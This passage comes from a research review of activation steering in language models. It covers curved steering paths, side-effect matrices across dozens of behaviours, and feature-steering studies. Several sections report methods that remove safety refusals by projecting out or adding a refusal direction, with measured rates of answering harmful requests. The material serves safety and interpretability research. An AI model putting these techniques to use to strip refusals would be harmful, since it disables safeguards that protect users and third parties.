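When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days rather than between them, but moved towards the centre of the circle. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius as the prompts became more uncertain. The middle of the circle is therefore not completely empty, and a model steered there may respond as if it were unsure of the day.

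If the gaps between days are empty, the curve's main advantage is that it passes through the real days in order. A series of straight steps from each day to the next would do that too. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, compared with 0.22 for the midpoint between Monday and Thursday. Neither study tested a path of straight steps between neighbouring days, so the gain may come more from knowing the order than from following a curve.

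Steering along a curve is better justified when the quantity is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then fitted a curve to the network's activations as a function of the car's position. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. The points on the curve between two measured positions correspond to real positions of the car.

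### Using the curve on ordinary text

A curve fitted to short, uniform questions may be in the wrong place for other text. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23.

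This favours adding a change to the activation over replacing it with a point on the curve. If σ(u) is the target point on the curve and c is the average activation for the current day, Gupta and colleagues use

h′ = h + σ(u) − c.

The edit moves the activation to another day but keeps the shift caused by the context. It requires knowing which day the text currently mentions.

### What the researcher must know in advance

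The researcher needs labelled examples, an order for the labels, and a choice between a closed curve and an open one. The activations can supply some of this information. Wurgaft and colleagues inferred the order of weekdays and months from the angles of the average activations, but used the known order for letters and ages.

Oozeer and colleagues tried to avoid these requirements by training an encoder, a small network that learned which activations lead to similar outputs. The encoder needed a list of possible answers, but not their order or a label for each prompt. Its paths scored much better than the curve on weekdays (0.0085 against 0.1011, where lower is better) and months (0.0456 against 0.1152), but worse on letters and ages. This comparison is also unequal because the new method replaced the whole activation.

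### Concepts without an obvious order

Personas are a harder test because, unlike days of the week, they have no set order. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models and linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. To move from one persona to another, they found the shortest route through these links and smoothed it into a curve. They added points on this curve to the model's activations as steering vectors.

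The table gives results in Llama-3.1-8B for 50 pairs whose routes deviated most from a straight line. Consistency is the average similarity between the model's replies at the same point on a path. Steady change is the share of steps on which a personality score moved in the right direction.

| Path | Consistency | Steady change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rotation from one direction to the other | 0.60 | 0.55 |
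| Route through neighbouring personas, unsmoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Smoothed route | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Rotation hardly helped. It also follows a curve, but one that doesn't depend on the other personas. The unsmoothed route produced almost two thirds of the gain in consistency, which supports the idea that passing through real examples matters more than the curve's exact shape. Smoothing produced most of the gain in how steady the change was. For pairs whose route was nearly straight, all the methods performed about equally well.

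Human raters also scored replies from the smoothed route as more natural than those from the straight line (3.82 against 3.41 out of 5). But natural, consistent replies don't prove that the model has blended the two personas, because a route that passes close to a third persona could produce convincing replies in that persona instead.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in artificial data whose curvature the researchers could set. Straight steering failed badly when the curvature was high, and the gap between straight and curved steering widened as steering strength increased.

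Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that curvature could explain why difference vectors are unreliable on some prompts, but they didn't test behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) found that a single straight direction was enough to control refusals from safety training. For refusals in other contexts, even combinations of five directions didn't capture all the variation that steering could produce. A curve might help with those, but someone would first have to find a meaningful path between one kind of refusal and another.

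## Unintended changes in language-model behaviour

Any edit to the activations can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, argues that a test of steering should measure the target behaviour at several strengths, the behaviours that should stay the same, and any loss of general ability. AxBench can't detect, for example, whether a vector for baseball also makes the model more flattering. Two larger studies looked for such effects across many behaviours.

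### Effectiveness and entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. Each edit aimed to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements), or to reduce social bias. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score afterwards, both from 0 to 1, then

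effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y)/(1 − y),

entanglement = √[mean of (y′ − y)²].

Effectiveness covers the datasets for the intended behaviour and divides each gain by the room left for improvement, so going from 0.80 to 0.85 scores 0.25. Entanglement covers all the other datasets. It squares the changes, so improvements count as much as declines, and a shift of 12 points in one of four datasets counts as much as a shift of 6 points in all four.

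Three of the five methods use a difference vector. DIM projects it out of the activations throughout the network. ACE works at one layer, where it sets the activation's component along the vector to its average for the negative examples instead of zero. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the vector. The other two methods add a different direction. PCA uses the one along which the activations vary most, and LAT uses the one along which differences between randomly paired activations vary most.

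The researchers discarded any setting that shifted the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement. One value is missing because no DIM setting passed this filter.

| Aim and model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, Gemma | – | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
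| Removing refusals, Llama | 6.70 | 7.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Removing refusals, Qwen | 4.62 | 9.68 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination, Llama | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Reducing hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Reducing bias, Llama | 5.61 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
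| Reducing bias, Qwen | 6.88 | 2.15 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

Projecting out a difference vector removed refusals far more effectively than adding one. This is little evidence about which direction is best, since DIM, ACE and CAA all find their directions by subtracting averages. Steering strength explains part of the gap. In Llama, the filter had ruled out the settings that worked. When Siu and colleagues dropped it, the model answered 52% of harmful validation requests with PCA, up from 7%, and 58% with LAT, up from 1%.

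An edit that does very little can also have a high ratio. LAT had a ratio above 7 for bias in two models, although no method closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

Removing refusals changed the scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and posing as a human, by 12.9 points on average, compared with 0.9 points for reasoning. Nearly all the change in social behaviours was for the worse. Across all the edits, 515 changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial, while 132 scores did not change. The harmful changes were also larger, and accounted for 84% of the entanglement.

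Two methods with the same aim can have opposite side effects. In Llama, PCA and CAA both raised the share of factual questions answered without hallucination by about half, though only to around 11% on the validation questions. But PCA made the model more faithful to a text supplied with the question, while CAA made it less faithful. The edits differed in direction, layer and the tokens they changed, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the opposite effects on faithfulness.

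The unintended effects also depend on the model. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another.

### Editing only when a condition is met

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which resembles reactive correction in image classifiers. This method compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector and applies the edit only if their cosine similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to separate prompts about the target behaviour from the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset.

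With neither the filter nor a condition, entanglement often more than doubled. With the condition, removing refusals was as effective as with no safeguard, and entanglement was close to its level with the filter. Much of this benefit comes from the design of the test, because most of the other datasets contain no harmful requests and a good detector leaves them unedited.

The condition didn't help with bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bias prompts resembling Alpaca's, which made the edit come on too often. Their detection scores don't fit this explanation well. In Llama, the detectors for implicit bias had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The detectors for factual hallucination scored lower, from 0.71 to 0.94, yet conditional steering generally worked well there. The bias detectors may instead have learned to recognise multiple-choice questions, which are common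 in the bias data and absent from Alpaca, and so triggered the edit in other multiple-choice tests. If so, the condition vector needed matched prompts as much as the steering vector did.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in one matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and strictness in refusing. Each vector came from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one version of the same prompt bringing out the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the intended behaviour: 52 in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

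Each vector was tested on 96 prompts from six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The contexts vary because a behaviour can change only on prompts where it can occur. The model answered each prompt four times at each of five steering strengths. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

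Each row of the resulting matrix belongs to a vector and each column to a measured behaviour. The entry for vector i and behaviour j is

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × (average slope of score j against the strength of vector i),

where wᵢ is the width of the range of strengths that left the text intact.

To check that effects recurred from prompt to prompt, Ong and colleagues divided each average slope by its standard error and set a cut-off that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This test could typically detect effects of 0.10 to 0.12 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, although that check covered just six cases. The effects ranked similarly in two halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

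These checks show that the ratings are repeatable but don't establish that they are correct. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement between the two met the preset standard on only four behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects passed the test, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

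### One row of the matrix

One vector should make the model explain its policy clearly when it declines a request and say what would change its answer. These were its largest side effects in Gemma-3-4B:

| Behaviour measured | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Initiative (offering suggestions nobody asked for) | +1.09 |
| Scaffolding (introducing basic ideas first) | +0.92 |
| Punchiness | −0.89 |

If the strengths ran from −0.02 to +0.02, a common range for this model, the average slope for initiative would be 1.09/0.04, or about 27 points per unit of strength. At that slope, raising the strength from zero to its maximum would add about 0.55 points, half the figure in the table, because the range also includes subtracting the vector. If the change varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, its standard error would be 1/√96, or 0.10, and an effect of 1.09 would be clearly distinguishable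 from zero.

Most of the prompts gave the model little reason to decline, so it could rarely show the intended behaviour, but it could still add background and suggestions to almost any answer.

Across the whole matrix, many vectors make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and scaffolding, or terser and punchier. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each model. It remained just as dominant after the researchers removed the statistical effect of length from the ratings, so a judge that simply rewards long answers doesn't explain it. But the vectors that followed the pattern most strongly also changed the length of answers most, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94.

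Some vectors affect more behaviours than others. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent affected 9. The vectors that affect the most behaviours differ between models. The behaviour being measured alone explains 34–49% of the variation in the size of effects, while the vector added alone explains 5–15%. Three of the nine strongest side effects in Gemma-3-4B were on initiative, and another three were on giving examples.

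### Predicting side effects before steering

Steering towards one behaviour can change another, and the effect often differs when the two are swapped. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects like these. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors, a common check before steering, can't predict such opposite effects because it has the same value whichever behaviour is steered. A low cosine with the refusal vector also didn't guarantee that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

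Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the two behaviours differently. From unsteered answers, they fitted a linear map W from activations at the edited layer to activations four or five layers later. They also trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is proportional to

rⱼ · (Wvᵢ).

The difference vector represents the edit, and the probe reads its likely effect.

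The researchers tested the forecast on each vector in turn, without using that vector's measured side effects to tune it. The predicted ranking of side effects had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Measurement noise limited the achievable correlation to 0.83 to 0.91. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine was right for 66–75% of its own top 10%, and the difference between it and the forecast could be due to chance. A list of behaviours that usually change a lot was better than the forecast at finding the largest effects. The forecast is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for replacing the tests.

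### Side effects of selected features

Steering with selected sparse autoencoder features had already caused similar problems. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5. But within that range, turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

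Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, with little or no loss of accuracy. Anthropic chose all the features by the texts that activate them, but those texts are an unreliable guide to the features' effects.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), feature steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning benchmarks. The model never refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), generated X-ray reports showed more unintended than intended changes. Many of the unintended changes made a vague report more descriptive, much like the elaboration in Ong and colleagues' matrix.

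In a later study, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested far more features, 300 in each of four models, but measured less of what users would notice. The two measures were how consistently a feature changed the next-token scores across contexts, and how many features in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. Duan then tried to predict both from properties of the feature that are available before steering.

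In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer other features than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean did better on both measures. The most useful predictor varied by model. Duan didn't test written answers, so these results don't show whether screening would have avoided a side effect like the one on age bias.

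In GPT-2-small, the best predictor of how many later features steering would disturb was crowding, or how many other features have directions close to the steered one. Steering with crowded features disturbed more of them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that crowded features also change refusals at much lower strengths than isolated ones, perhaps because pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours. The features that are easiest to steer with may therefore be among the least precise.

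### What a matched pair can cure

Side effects can come from an impure vector, from too strong an edit, or from behaviours that share machinery in the model.

Matching directly addresses impurity, as it did with the length of the formal letters. But Ong and colleagues used matched prompts and still found more than 20 side effects per vector, so unrelated differences in subject or wording are unlikely to be the main cause. Their prompts could still differ in the kind of answer they elicit. For example, a prompt that calls for a clear explanation also calls for a longer answer, unless both prompts in the pair specify the length.

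Too much steering strength clearly does damage, since Claude's MMLU accuracy fell outside the range from −5 to 5. But excessive strength doesn't explain the effects on age bias and immigration inside that range, or the effects in Ong and colleagues' matrix, which excludes strengths that broke the text. The effects in the matrix also grew roughly in proportion to strength, so halving the strength would roughly halve both the intended change and the side effects, leaving their ratio about the same. Matching can help indirectly, because a purer vector may produce the same intended change with a shorter step.

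Many of the remaining side effects most likely arise because behaviours share mechanisms inside the model. Some links may be unavoidable, since an answer kept to the bare minimum has little room for examples. But pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered answers made up about 12–17% of the side effects, no more than their share of all pairs. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in overlapping directions.

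Overlap between steering vectors can't fully explain their side effects. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They also cite a study by Bhandari and colleagues in which personality vectors still interfered with each other after being made perpendicular. Later layers can connect two behaviours even if their vectors don't overlap at the edited layer. Even a perfectly matched pair of inputs can't prevent this, because the vector may already accurately capture how the model represents the intended behaviour.

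Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit the damage by changing the step. If δ is the change in the activation, they estimate the damage as

δᵀΣδ,

where Σ records how strongly ordinary activations use each direction and each combination of directions. They keep the activation's length fixed, choose how closely it should align with the steering direction d, and search for the least damaging activation that meets both conditions. At the same success rate, this gave up to 20% higher accuracy on other tasks than simply adding the vector.

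If the step can be any length but must move the activation a given distance along d, the least damaging step is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. A linear probe's weights have the same form. In the early truthfulness experiments, steering with probe weights disturbed ordinary text less than steering with the difference vector, but it also improved truthfulness less. Edits that move an activation equally far along d can change the model's behaviour by different amounts.
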